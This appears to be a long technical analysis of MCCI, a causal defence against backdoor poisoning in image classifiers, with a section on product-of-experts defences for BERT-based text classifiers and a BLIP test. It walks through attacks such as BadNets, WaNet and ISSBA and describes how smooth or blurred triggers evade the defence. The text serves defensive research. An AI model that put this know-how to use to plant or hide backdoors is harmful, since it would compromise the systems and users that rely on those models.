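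MCCI's indicator branch for CIFAR-10 has the same layers as this detector, but it is trained differently and outputs 100 numbers instead of two. Only two of the six attacks that Hu and colleagues use, BadNets and Blend, were among the triggers in the 2021 tests. WaNet warps the image smoothly and adds no sharp edges, so there is less reason to expect it to leave a trace.

### Why the small branch should learn the trigger

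In the diagram of MCCI, the final layer is a single fully connected layer. Such a layer multiplies each entry of the joined list by a weight and adds up the results, which means that the two branches contribute separately to the score of each class:

$$s = W_1 z + W_2 z_f + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. The gradient with respect to the labelled class's score is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives that class. Its magnitude is large when $p_y$ is low and approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1.

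Suppose a classifier with only two classes, "cat" and "ship", is trained on a patched image of a cat labelled "ship". The image branch has recognised the cat and puts "cat" 4 points ahead. If the indicator branch contributes nothing, "ship" has a probability of $1/(1+e^4) = 0.018$ and the gradient has size 0.982, which pushes the image branch hard towards "ship". If the indicator branch has already learned the patch and adds 9 points to "ship", then "ship" leads by 5 points and has a probability of 0.993. The gradient shrinks to 0.007, so the image branch can go on recognising the cat.

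The small indicator branch has to learn the patch before the image branch does. If the image branch learns it first, the indicator branch gets almost no gradient from poisoned pictures, and the network follows rule Q. ResNet-18 can learn the patch, since the BadNets attack on it succeeds every time when there is no defence.

There is good evidence that networks learn triggers quickly. Zeng and colleagues trained a small network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. After one pass through the data, it gave the target label to around 95% of triggered images, while its training accuracy was still below 30%. They had optimised this trigger for strength, and cruder smooth triggers took longer to learn. The ABL defence relies on the same pattern to pick out suspicious images by their unusually low loss early in training.

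But these results compare the trigger with the content inside one network, so they do not show that a small network trained on spectra learns a patch sooner than a ResNet-18 trained on pixels. The detector experiment makes this plausible, because the patch was much easier to find in the spectrum.

Hu and colleagues place more emphasis on the small size of the indicator branch, which they say limits it to simple patterns. That guards against the indicator branch also learning to recognise animals and ships, but it does not stop the image branch from learning the patch.

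MCCI adds the scores of its two branches. At prediction time, it feeds the same clean spectrum to the indicator branch for every picture, so $W_2 z_f$ is the same ten numbers each time. The defended classifier is therefore the image branch plus a fixed offset for each class. If the image branch has learned the trigger, the clean spectrum can counter it only by lowering the score of "ship" by the same amount for every picture.

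### The same idea in text classification

Two years before MCCI, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, used a small model to keep a backdoor out of a large one that classifies text. The small model consists of the first few layers of a language model such as BERT, and both models read the same text. If $b$ and $p$ are the class probabilities from the small and the large model, training applies the cross-entropy loss to

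$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

where $\beta$ sets the influence of the small model. This combination is known as a product of experts, because it multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the result. After training, the defender discards the small model.

Adding scores before a softmax amounts to multiplying probabilities, so MCCI with a single final layer is also a product of experts, with $\beta = 1$. Liu and colleagues give the same gradient argument, including for text without a trigger. On such text, the small model should spread its probability evenly over the classes, so the large model learns as it would alone.

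They tested the product of experts on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". With rare words as the trigger, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 97.81% to 9.98%. A trigger made of a particular sentence structure was harder to defend against, and the rate fell from 95.83% to 29.06%. A model trained on clean data mistakenly gave the target label to 11.18% of the texts with the rare-word trigger and 25.22% of those with the sentence-structure trigger.

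Liu and colleagues don't report a recovery rate, but it can be worked out for SST-2. The clean model's low figures indicate that the test texts did not belong to the target class. Since SST-2 has only two labels, any of these texts that is not assigned the target label gets its original one. The product of experts therefore recovered about 90% of the texts with rare words and 71% of those with the sentence structure. The rate can't be worked out this way for AG News, their news dataset, because it has four classes.

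Unlike MCCI, the full method, denoised product of experts, has an extra step to deal with the wrong labels, which remain in the data and can still slightly mislead the large model. One version of this step, R-Drop, penalises the model for changing its answer when different random parts of it are switched off. On AG News with rare-word triggers, this raised clean accuracy from 89.76% to 94.87%. Another version gives less weight to training examples about which the small model is very confident.

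*Trap and Replace* (2022) trains the large part of an image classifier to keep the picture's content by adding a second task, reconstructing the picture. It reports that this confines the backdoor to a small subnetwork and leaves the rest largely uncontaminated, so the defender has to deal only with the small part.

### The spectrum still contains the cat

The indicator branch receives the picture's DCT spectrum, which contains all the information in the picture because the DCT is invertible. Hu and colleagues write that a picture contains richer semantic features than its spectrum, but this is wrong as a statement about information. So only the limits of the small network keep the picture's content out of the indicator branch.

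They expect its low capacity to be enough. Yet Zeng and colleagues also trained a network with almost the same layers to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and it reached 85.50% accuracy, close to the 87.27% average of the undefended ResNet-18 models in the MCCI experiments. Half a million weights are therefore enough to classify these pictures well, at least when the input is pixels.

The arrangement of the numbers is probably the bigger obstacle. A convolutional network detects small local patterns in the same way wherever they occur. This suits a picture, where an ear is a compact shape that can be anywhere. In a spectrum, the ear is spread over all 1,024 weights of each colour channel, and adjacent weights correspond to stripes of similar width rather than to adjacent places in the picture. One could test this by training the indicator branch alone on the spectra of clean pictures and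 measuring its accuracy, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

Size is an even weaker safeguard on the ImageNet subset. The layers that Hu and colleagues list for the larger indicator branch total about 5.3 million weights. The image branch is an EfficientNet, and the smallest network in that family also has about 5.3 million weights. They do not state which EfficientNet they used, so the two branches may have been about the same size.

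Invertibility lets the indicator branch use anything in the image that reveals the trigger, not only high frequencies. This may be how it handles WaNet.

### Evidence for the division of labour

Hu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the embeddings from both branches for BadNets on CIFAR-10. t-SNE draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane, with similar lists close together where possible. The embeddings from the image branch form one cluster per class, and pictures of cats with the patch fall in the cat cluster. The embeddings from the indicator branch form two clusters, a small one for poisoned pictures and a large one for clean pictures of every class.

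This is the desired pattern, but the plots cover only one attack, and t-SNE can hide a small difference between patched and clean cats that would still affect the final layer's output.

For all six attacks, Hu and colleagues tested the trained network by giving it clean CIFAR-10 pictures together with the spectra of poisoned ones. If the indicator branch has learned the trigger, it should override the content and make the network predict the target label for every picture. Only the 10% of pictures that belong to the target class would then be classified correctly.

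| Attack | Clean pictures classified correctly with an averaged poisoned spectrum (%) | With the spectrum of one poisoned picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10.27 | 10.03 |
| Blend | 10.35 | 10.46 |
| WaNet | 13.27 | 10.63 |
| ISSBA | 10.04 | 10.32 |
| LC | 19.67 | 21.09 |
| TUAP | 61.84 | 39.92 |

For the first four attacks, the indicator branch almost completely determines the prediction. Its influence is slightly weaker with LC, perhaps because the patched training pictures actually show ships, so the image branch supplies part of the score. With TUAP, most clean pictures are still classified correctly when paired with the averaged poisoned spectrum, so much of the evidence for the target label must come from the image branch. Perhaps neither branch alone is enough to produce the target label, which would fit TUAP's low success rate on CIFAR-10 once MCCI substitutes a clean spectrum.

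The test shows that the indicator branch has learned the trigger, but it can't rule out that the image branch has learned it too. A variant of MCCI is more informative about this. Each branch makes its own class prediction, training uses a weighted sum of the two, and the defender keeps only the image branch. On CIFAR-10, the image branch alone had an attack success rate between 0% and 3% for all six attacks, and a recovery rate between 76% and 85%. The results for WaNet and TUAP are identical in every figure, including those without a defence, so one set may be a copying error, and TUAP is the attack for which reliable figures matter most.

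Hu and colleagues have no proof that the branches will divide the work this way, and they suggest adding a loss term that would penalise overlap between the two embeddings. CBD, the earlier causal defence, does something similar by minimising the information that its clean model shares with a deliberately backdoored one.

### Choices and published settings

Anyone building such a classifier has to choose an indicator, the sizes of the two branches, and the point where they join.

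The indicator must be available before training starts, which rules out detectors that examine an already backdoored model. The DCT meets this condition and requires little computation.

An indicator branch can also be too small. When Zeng and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10, a linear model found 28.41% of the BadNets patches, a five-layer network found 77.33%, and the six-layer network found 90.50%, although the last two differ by only about 13,000 weights. The image branch can vary more in size and design. Hu and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with VGG-16, an older and larger network, and with MobileNet-v2, which has only a few million weights. Against BadNets, both still recovered more than 83% of triggered pictures.

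The published default is to join the embeddings before the final layer. Summing two separate predictions instead lets the defender remove the indicator branch after training, without needing a clean spectrum.

In the main experiments, at the default poisoning rate of 10%, Hu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 90. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, was $10^{-4}$. They did not use random cropping or flipping of the training pictures. Adding both on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 86.73% to 92.33% under BadNets and from 78.19% to 91.22% under ISSBA.

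They also claim that MCCI needs "24%–215% less training time" than other defences. Training time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they most likely mean that the other methods took 24% to 215% longer than MCCI. In that case, MCCI took 19% to 68% less time.

Even so, the comparison is hard to interpret because it measures the time until a model exceeds 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and CBD, one of the methods timed, never exceeds 78.37% in the main results. CBD does pass 85% under some attacks when training includes random crops and flips, so the timing may come from those runs, but Hu and colleagues do not say so. They also leave ASD out of the comparison. MCCI plausibly saves time because it trains in one stage, while ABL, CBD and DBD each need two or three, but these figures do not establish how much.

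## Asking for the clean prediction and checking the answer

After training, MCCI still classifies a patched cat image as a ship when given the image's own spectrum, because the indicator branch detects the patch and adds a large score for "ship". To get the original label back, the defender replaces only the spectrum and keeps the picture unchanged.

### The spectrum swap

For every picture $x$ that arrives, the network goes through three steps:

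1. The image branch turns $x$ into its embedding, with the trigger still in the pixels.
2. The indicator branch receives a stored clean spectrum $c$ in place of the spectrum of $x$.
3. The final layer $C$ joins the two embeddings and computes the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \; C\big([f_{\text{image}}(x),\, f_{\text{indicator}}(c)]\big)_k$$

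Clean and triggered pictures get the same treatment, so the defender doesn't have to decide whether a picture looks suspicious or set a detection threshold, and there is no detector that could miss an attack. However, clean pictures also lose their own spectrum, which may have helped the classifier.

Hu and colleagues tried two versions of $c$, the average spectrum of 100 clean pictures and the spectrum of one clean picture chosen at random. They took both from a clean validation set, even though they assume that the defender has access only to the poisoned data. This is a small problem in practice, because a defender can take her own photograph, which will not contain the attacker's trigger.

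She could also pick a training picture at random, which is clean nine times out of ten at the default poisoning rate. If she picked a poisoned one, she would find out quickly, because for most attacks a poisoned spectrum makes the network give the target label to nearly every input.

### What the swap does to the class scores

If the final layer is a single linear layer, as in the diagram of MCCI, the two branches simply add their scores. Suppose a patched cat arrives and only two classes matter (the numbers are invented):

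| | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Image branch | 4 | 1 |
| Indicator branch, picture's own spectrum | −3 | 5 |
| Total without the swap | 1 | 6 |
| Indicator branch, clean spectrum | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Total with the swap | 4.2 | 0.9 |

The swap changed the top prediction from "ship", with a probability of 0.993, to "cat", with a probability of 0.964. The image branch gave the same scores with and without the swap.

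Suppose training went less well and the image branch also learned the patch, so that it gives this picture 7 points for "ship". After the swap the totals are 4.2 and 6.9, so the answer is still "ship". A constant large enough to fix this would also lower the "ship" score of real ship photographs by more than 2.7 further points.

The indicator branch's contribution no longer depends on the image, so the defender can compute it once, add it to the final layer's biases and delete the branch. She then deploys an ordinary ResNet-18 that runs no slower than an undefended one.

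All this depends on the final layer being linear. Hu and colleagues describe $C$ only as a "composited classification layer". If it contained a hidden layer, the correction could vary from picture to picture.

The defender could also keep the indicator branch and classify each picture twice, once with its own spectrum and once with the clean one. A patched picture of a cat would be classified first as "ship" and then as "cat", and the disagreement would be a sign of an attack. This requires one extra pass through the small branch. Hu and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how often the two answers would also differ for clean pictures.

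### One clean picture or the average of a hundred

Hu and colleagues varied how many pictures went into the average on CIFAR-10, for every attack except TUAP, and found that using more than five brought little improvement. For the single-picture version, they drew between 5 and 100 clean pictures and used each one's spectrum in turn. The results varied little between pictures, so they concluded that any clean picture would work.

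The two versions differ more than this suggests. The DCT is linear, so averaging the raw weights of 100 photographs gives the spectrum of their average image. Fine detail differs between photographs and mostly cancels out. For unrelated photographs, a typical high-frequency weight shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size (1/√100), compared with about 45% when averaging five. The 100-picture average is therefore smoother than any real photograph, and the indicator branch was never trained on anything like it.

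This would fit a pattern in the main results, which cover six attacks on each of two datasets. The average gave the lower attack success rate in 8 of the 12 cases, as expected from an input so unlike a sharp-edged trigger. The single picture gave the higher recovery rate in 8 of the 12, perhaps because it resembles what the indicator branch learned from. But many of the differences are small, and Hu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

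### Results by attack and dataset

The table gives results for the average spectrum before the slash and for a single picture after it. For GTSRB, Hu and colleagues tested four attacks, using only the average spectrum.

| Dataset and attack | CA (%) | ASR (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 86.73 / 86.17 | 0.50 / 2.62 | 85.64 / 85.08 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 85.83 / 85.23 | 1.94 / 1.07 | 80.05 / 78.18 |
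| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 81.04 / 85.56 | 15.54 / 7.75 | 75.98 / 80.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 78.19 / 79.22 | 1.02 / 3.38 | 78.93 / 79.71 |
| CIFAR-10, LC | 85.51 / 85.50 | 0.48 / 1.23 | 81.43 / 79.62 |
| CIFAR-10, TUAP | 86.56 / 86.53 | 0.73 / 2.54 | 85.18 / 85.40 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 70.51 / 70.24 | 0.48 / 1.82 | 70.44 / 70.67 |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 70.89 / 70.20 | 2.58 / 3.32 | 66.94 / 66.54 |
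| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 69.72 / 70.21 | 0.06 / 0.51 | 60.20 / 69.56 |
| ImageNet subset, ISSBA | 70.77 / 70.00 | 0.01 / 0.76 | 28.16 / 38.32 |
| ImageNet subset, LC | 69.96 / 69.56 | 0.43 / 0.14 | 65.26 / 67.99 |
| ImageNet subset, TUAP | 69.23 / 69.22 | 10.16 / 8.87 | 60.65 / 65.01 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.57 | 0.00 | 95.23 |
| GTSRB, Blend | 97.62 | 0.00 | 94.36 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 96.27 | 0.15 | 88.98 |
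| GTSRB, ISSBA | 97.34 | 0.00 | 96.46 |

(For the ImageNet subset, Hu and colleagues print average recovery rates of 65.28% and 67.33%. Their own rows average 58.6% and 63.0%.)

The MCCI paper describes the method's recovery rate as "nearly equivalent" to its clean accuracy, meaning that it recovers every triggered picture whose clean version it can classify. On CIFAR-10, this holds for BadNets, ISSBA and TUAP, where the two rates are within about 1.5 points of each other. For Blend, LC and WaNet, the recovery rate is between 4 and 7 points lower than the clean accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, recovery from ISSBA collapses, even though MCCI almost never predicts the target label.

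Some of the shortfall with Blend may have nothing to do with the backdoor. A faint Hello Kitty across the whole picture makes a cat harder for any classifier to recognise, even an unpoisoned one. Training a network on clean data and measuring its accuracy on triggered pictures would show how much this matters and give a realistic ceiling for each attack, but Hu and colleagues don't report this figure.

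WaNet succeeded most often on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 15.54% and 7.75%, plausibly because its smooth warp gives the indicator branch a weaker signal. On the other two datasets, its success rate was about 0.5% or less.

MCCI lowers clean accuracy only slightly in most cases. Undefended CIFAR-10 models reached about 87%, and MCCI's accuracy was within about 2.5 points of that under BadNets, Blend, LC and TUAP. Under ISSBA, it fell by eight to ten points. Random cropping and flipping during training made up for this loss and raised the recovery rate to 91.05%. The same augmentations raised the recovery rate to about 92% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet.

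These augmented runs also help to show which pictures Hu and colleagues include in each rate. Under BadNets, the recovery rate was 92.55% and the attack success rate 1.34%. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the nine non-target classes can contribute at most 90 points to the recovery rate. At least 2.55 points would have to come from the target class, and those pictures would also count as successful attacks if the success rate included them. So the success rate must leave out the target class. The recovery rate apparently includes it, which would explain the total of 109% for CBD against Blend.

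Hu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, from 5% to 70%, only for BadNets on CIFAR-10. In those tests, a single clean picture did almost as well as the averaged spectrum. The mean attack success rate was 2% with the single picture and 1% with the averaged spectrum, and mean clean accuracy and recovery were again 82% and 81%. Because these mean success rates are so low, the attack's success rate cannot have exceeded 15% with a single picture or 9% with the averaged spectrum at any poisoning rate tested.

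Clean accuracy was about 86% at the default rate of 10%, so it must have dropped at some of these rates, most likely the highest. At 70% poisoning, only 15,000 of the 50,000 training pictures are clean, and if the indicator branch accounts for the poisoned ones as intended, the image branch learns little about cats and frogs from them.

### Pre-trained models

Many classifiers are built by fine-tuning, which means adapting a large model that someone else has trained to a new task. An attacker can poison the fine-tuning data. To apply MCCI in this setting, the defender uses the pre-trained model as the image branch, adds an indicator branch and fine-tunes the two together.

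Hu and colleagues did this with two image models, ViT and CLIP. They fine-tuned ViT, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles, on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch. For CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, they used photographs of fashion products and a 22-by-22-pixel patch.

| Model and clean spectrum | CA (%) | ASR (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, no defence | 96.45 | 97.00 | not given |
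| ViT, average | 84.21 | 0.00 | 75.31 |
| ViT, single picture | 97.34 | 0.00 | 96.39 |
| CLIP, no defence | 96.20 | 99.72 | not given |
| CLIP, average | 95.83 | 2.72 | 92.02 |
| CLIP, single picture | 95.47 | 3.02 | 91.24 |

With ViT, using the average spectrum instead of a single picture lowers clean accuracy by 13 points and recovery by 21. Hu and colleagues do not comment on the gap, although it contradicts their conclusion from the smaller networks that the choice hardly matters.

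If the final layer is linear and both rows come from the same trained network, the two versions differ only in ten constants, one per class. Those constants could lower accuracy by 13 points only if the average spectrum put some classes at such a disadvantage that the network rarely chose them, even for clear examples. Never predicting one class would lower accuracy by about ten points. Per-class accuracies would show whether this happened, but Hu and colleagues did not publish them. A defender can guard against this by testing several clean spectra on a few clean pictures and keeping the most accurate one.

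They also tested BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. The attacker's patch was meant to make it reply "I do not want to answer". BLIP's results appear in the same columns as the others, but they are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means the model assigns the answer a higher probability.

With the averaged spectrum, the figure for the correct answer was 0.13 on clean pictures and 0.38 on triggered ones. The figure for the attacker's reply on triggered pictures was 3.21, compared with 0.00 without a defence. A figure of 3.21 corresponds to a likelihood of $e^{-3.21}$, or about 4%, so the defence made the model much less likely to give the attacker's reply. With a single clean picture, the three figures were 0.13, 0.25 and 3.71. These figures do not measure how many questions the model answered correctly. The sum of two scores does not describe this case either, because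 the joined embeddings go into a text decoder, which is itself a network.

### Earlier methods that subtract a bias

Several years before MCCI, computer-vision researchers used counterfactual predictions against unwanted shortcuts, though not against attackers. Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) studied models that name the relation between two objects in a picture, such as "person riding bike", in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*. Annotators often write just "on", so models trained on their labels predict "on" far too often.

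Their remedy is to run the model twice. In the second run, they replace the visual features of the two objects with a dummy, either a list of zeros or the average over the training set, and keep everything else, including the names of the objects. The scores from this run reflect context alone. Subtracting them from the original scores leaves the part that comes from the objects' visual features.

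MCCI also feeds in a stand-in, sometimes an average, but it replaces the suspect evidence instead of the useful evidence and subtracts nothing. When branches add their scores, as in $s = W_1 z + W_2 z_f + b$, the difference is smaller than it seems. The defender can then

- swap the spectrum, which gives $W_1 z + W_2 z_f^{\text{clean}} + b$,
- subtract the scores for a dummy picture with embedding $z_0$, which gives $W_1 z - W_1 z_0$,
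- or ignore the indicator branch, which gives $W_1 z + b$.

In each case, the picture contributes $W_1 z$ and the rest is one constant per class, so counterfactual reasoning here only requires choosing those constants.

The methods differ when the branches combine nonlinearly. In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer questions about images but rely too much on the question's wording. Such a model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of green bananas, because bananas in the training data are usually yellow. The researchers trained a joint model together with branches that receive only the question or only the image. At prediction time, they computed what the model would answer from the question alone and subtracted it from the full prediction.

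Two earlier methods, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, also trained a question-only branch but discarded it afterwards. Niu and colleagues object that this loses useful context, since the words "what colour" rightly narrow the answer to colours. This matters less when defending against backdoors, because a trigger contains no useful hint about the original label.

*Counterfactual VQA* also measured separately how much came from training with the extra branches and how much from the subtraction. The test set, VQA-CP v2, deliberately has different common answers from the training set. For one model and one way of combining the branches:

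| Version of the model | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.09 |
| Extra branches in training, discarded afterwards | 48.27 |
| Extra branches in training, question-only scores subtracted | 55.05 |

Training accounted for 11 of the 18 points gained, and subtraction for the other 7. The split was similar for two other models. Training's share was even larger with a different method of combining the branches.

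The choice of stand-in for the missing inputs greatly affected accuracy. Niu and colleagues got their 55.05% by giving every answer the same score when the image was missing. Accuracy was 38.06% when they instead used the frequencies of the answers in the training set, and 27.52%, well below ordinary training, when they let the model learn a separate constant for each answer. Their set-up differs from MCCI's, but these figures make ViT's trouble with the average spectrum less surprising.

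Tang, Huang and Zhang (2020), in *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad*, came closest to MCCI in combining causal adjustment during training with a counterfactual at prediction. They studied datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. They argue that momentum, the running average of past updates that smooths training, pulls the features of every picture towards the common classes. Their method approximates the adjustment formula during training, then subtracts the part of each class score that comes from this pull at prediction. The amount subtracted depends on the picture and is scaled by a parameter $\alpha$, whereas MCCI applies the same correction to every input.

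### How much the swap contributes

The swap is necessary as long as the indicator branch contributes to the prediction. When Hu and colleagues gave the trained network triggered CIFAR-10 images with an averaged poisoned spectrum, it returned the target label for 100% of them under BadNets, Blend and ISSBA, 97.54% under WaNet and 94.02% under LC.

Under TUAP, the figure was only 64.47%. Clean pictures with the same spectrum received the target label at most 48% of the time, since 61.84% were still classified correctly and only a tenth of the test set belongs to the target class. Both tests used the same spectrum, so the difference of at least 16 points must come from the image branch reacting to the TUAP trigger itself.

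The variant that discards the indicator branch after training shows how much a clean spectrum adds beyond silencing that branch. Its recovery rates, which Hu and colleagues give in whole percentages, are close to those of the full method:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ARR, image branch alone (%) | ARR, average spectrum (%) | ARR, single picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85 | 85.64 | 85.08 |
| Blend | 76 | 80.05 | 78.18 |
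| WaNet | 81 | 75.98 | 80.19 |
| ISSBA | 77 | 78.93 | 79.71 |
| LC | 83 | 81.43 | 79.62 |
| TUAP | 81 | 85.18 | 85.40 |

The average over the six attacks is 80.5% for the image branch alone and just over 81% for either kind of clean spectrum. (The TUAP entry in the first column may be a copying error.) Most of the benefit therefore seems to come during training. The split in *Counterfactual VQA* supports the same conclusion.

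This comparison has a weakness because the variant trains on a weighted sum of two separate predictions. If these are raw scores, the variant is the additive form of MCCI with the indicator's contribution set to zero at the end. If they are probabilities, the two sets of figures come from networks that were trained under different conditions.

In the original design, dropping the indicator branch could skew the predictions, because the two branches learn together and their scores are tuned to each other. Suppose the indicator branch subtracts 2 points from "ship" whenever a spectrum looks clean, and the image branch has learned to add 2 points to compensate. Without the indicator branch, every picture would score 2 points too high for "ship". Swapping in a clean spectrum avoids this because the indicator branch still subtracts the 2 points.

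A direct test would train MCCI once and measure its accuracy under three conditions: with a clean spectrum, with the indicator's contribution set to zero, and with ten constants fitted to a handful of clean pictures. Hu and colleagues report accuracy for such a network only with the clean spectrum.

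## When the clean prediction fails

The spectrum swap does not help if the image branch has learned the trigger, so an attacker who knows how MCCI works will look for a trigger that the indicator branch misses. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on CIFAR-10.

### Blurred pictures and a smooth trigger

In the milder test, the attacker blurs her poisoned pictures after adding the BadNets patch, which removes the high frequencies the patch added. She leaves the clean training pictures sharp. In the harsher test, she uses a trigger designed to be smooth. In the table, results before the slash are for the average clean spectrum, and results after it are for a single picture's spectrum.

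| Attack on CIFAR-10 | CA (%) | ASR (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets without blur | 86.73 / 86.17 | 0.50 / 2.62 | 85.64 / 85.08 |
| BadNets, median blur | 85.37 / 85.27 | 1.64 / 2.93 | 75.86 / 76.41 |
| BadNets, Gaussian blur | 84.65 / 85.51 | 5.12 / 3.25 | 70.06 / 70.98 |
| BadNets, averaging blur | 84.65 / 85.98 | 3.32 / 3.22 | 64.05 / 63.20 |
| Smooth trigger | 84.62 / 84.34 | 99.34 / 99.34 | 10.00 / 10.00 |

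Blurring hardly helps the attacker, whose success rate stays at about 5% or below, but it lowers the recovery rate by 9 to 22 points. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, since a blurred 32-by-32-pixel image of a cat is hard for any classifier to recognise. Of the three filters, the median filter gave the highest recovery, which fits this explanation because it keeps edges sharper than an averaging filter does. Measuring the effect would require an unpoisoned network's accuracy on blurred images, which Hu and colleagues do not report.

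Blurring is also a fairly easy test, because the clean training pictures stay sharp and the blur itself distinguishes the poisoned ones. A spectrum with almost no high frequencies is as unusual as one with too many, and the indicator branch can learn to associate either with the label "ship".

Against the smooth trigger, MCCI has a recovery rate of 10%, the same as a classifier that always predicts "ship", so it recovers essentially nothing. Clean accuracy is still above 84%, so a defender who tests the model on clean pictures sees no problem.

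This probably happens because a picture with this trigger has a spectrum much like a clean one's. Without an easy clue, the small indicator branch never learns to predict "ship" in the image branch's place, so training keeps adjusting the image branch until that branch learns the trigger. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because WaNet's warp is also smooth and MCCI kept WaNet's success rate below 16%. How quickly the network learns the trigger probably matters too. Hu and colleagues based their trigger's design on earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, in which a network learned such a trigger almost fully in one pass through the data.

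In the earlier example with invented scores, a smooth trigger might lead the image branch alone to give "ship" 9 points and "cat" still 4, while the picture's own spectrum contributes about as much as a clean one. Swapping in a clean spectrum would then change the total for "cat" from 4.3 to 4.2 and the total for "ship" from 9.0 to 8.9, so "ship" would still score higher. The defender's choice of clean spectrum also makes no difference, which fits the identical results in the table.

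Comparing the predictions with and without the swap gives no warning for such a picture, because both are "ship". Making the same comparison across the training set is more informative. If 10% of the training pictures are poisoned, a working indicator branch should make the prediction change for roughly 9% of the set (the remaining 1% are poisoned pictures that really show ships). If almost no predictions change, either the data are clean or the indicator branch has missed the trigger. The defender can't tell which, but she knows the swap is not protecting her.

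Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the spectrum may fail against triggers designed to evade the indicator branch. (They give "high-frequency triggers" as the example, presumably a slip for low-frequency ones.)

### Fine-tuning on 25 pictures

To repair the compromised network, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on 25 clean pictures. This cut the smooth trigger's success rate to 6.45% with the average spectrum and 9.01% with the spectrum of a single picture. The recovery rate rose to about 75% in both cases, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

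This defence retrains the network's weights, which a defender could do without building an indicator branch. Fine-tuning an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 on the same 25 pictures would show whether MCCI contributes anything here, but Hu and colleagues did not include that comparison.

The 25 pictures also need to be clean, but Hu and colleagues drew them at random from the training set and do not explain how they made sure of this. At their default poisoning rate of 10%, a random 25 would contain 2.5 poisoned pictures on average, and the chance that all 25 are clean is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%. A defender has to check the pictures herself, which is quick for 25 of them, since a cat labeled "ship" is easy to spot even when the trigger is invisible. This check is useless against a clean-label attack because every label is correct, so she would then need pictures from a source that the attacker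 can't reach.

Other work on repairing models uses more trusted data. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) repaired models under all six attacks they tested with 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures, and lost at most 2% in accuracy. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5% of the data. They also note that poisoning more pictures helps the backdoor survive repair but makes it easier to detect.

The 25-picture result covers one trigger, which the attacker designed to evade the spectrum-based defence but not to survive fine-tuning. An attacker who expected both defences might do better.

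### A wrong label that is not the attacker's

On the ImageNet subset, MCCI fails in another way against ISSBA, the attack that adds a different invisible pattern to each picture. Almost no pictures still get the target label, but most don't get their original label back.

| Defence against ISSBA, ImageNet subset | CA (%) | ASR (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCCI, average spectrum | 70.77 | 0.01 | 28.16 |
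| MCCI, single picture | 70.00 | 0.76 | 38.32 |
| DBD | 65.74 | 10.90 | 57.74 |
| ABL | 67.76 | 43.58 | 21.77 |
| ASD | 68.97 | 9.63 | 13.26 |
| CBD | 44.89 | 100.00 | 9.45 |

(One picture in this test set is about 0.03% of the total, so the figure of 0.01% can't be exact for a single run.)

With the average spectrum, about 28% of triggered pictures get the right label and about 72% get a wrong one that the attacker did not choose. DBD labels 57.74% correctly, so the pictures must still contain enough information to classify them. DBD first trains its network on pictures without labels, so at that stage the network cannot connect the trigger pattern with the target label.

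Hu and colleagues do not discuss the cause, so this explanation is an inference from their figures. If the final layer is linear, triggered pictures get the same ten constants as clean ones. Accuracy on clean pictures reaches 70% with these constants, so they are not the main problem. The image branch must be producing poor scores for triggered pictures.

Those scores also seem to be close together. Using a single picture's spectrum instead of the average changes clean accuracy by less than a point but recovery by ten points. If both rows come from the same trained network, a small shift in the constants is enough to change which class scores highest for many triggered pictures.

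One reason the clean prediction fails on ISSBA could be that the image branch never has to recognise a cat through the pattern. Every training picture with the pattern has the target label, and once the indicator branch accounts for that label, the image branch gets almost no gradient from these pictures. This does little harm with BadNets, whose patch leaves most of the cat untouched, but ISSBA changes pixels all over the picture.

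But the same is true of ISSBA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where MCCI's recovery rate was within a point of its clean accuracy. The pattern may be different on the larger pictures. It comes from a neural network that Hu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs. If they trained the network separately on each dataset, it had about a fifth as many pictures to learn from on the ImageNet subset as on CIFAR-10, and it may have produced a cruder, stronger pattern. Measuring how much the pattern changes the pixels in each dataset would test this.

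If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 8% of the triggered pictures would get the target label by chance. The actual share is close to zero, so the errors probably fall on a few other classes, perhaps ones with a lot of fine texture. A breakdown of the predicted labels would show whether this is right.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the recovery rate, but she may still notice this failure. If the indicator branch works, the training pictures whose predictions change after the swap are mostly the poisoned ones. She can check the clean predictions for a sample of these pictures by eye. If the predictions are wrong, she can correct the labels by hand and continue training on these pictures, which would supply the triggered cats labelled "cat" that the poisoned data lack.

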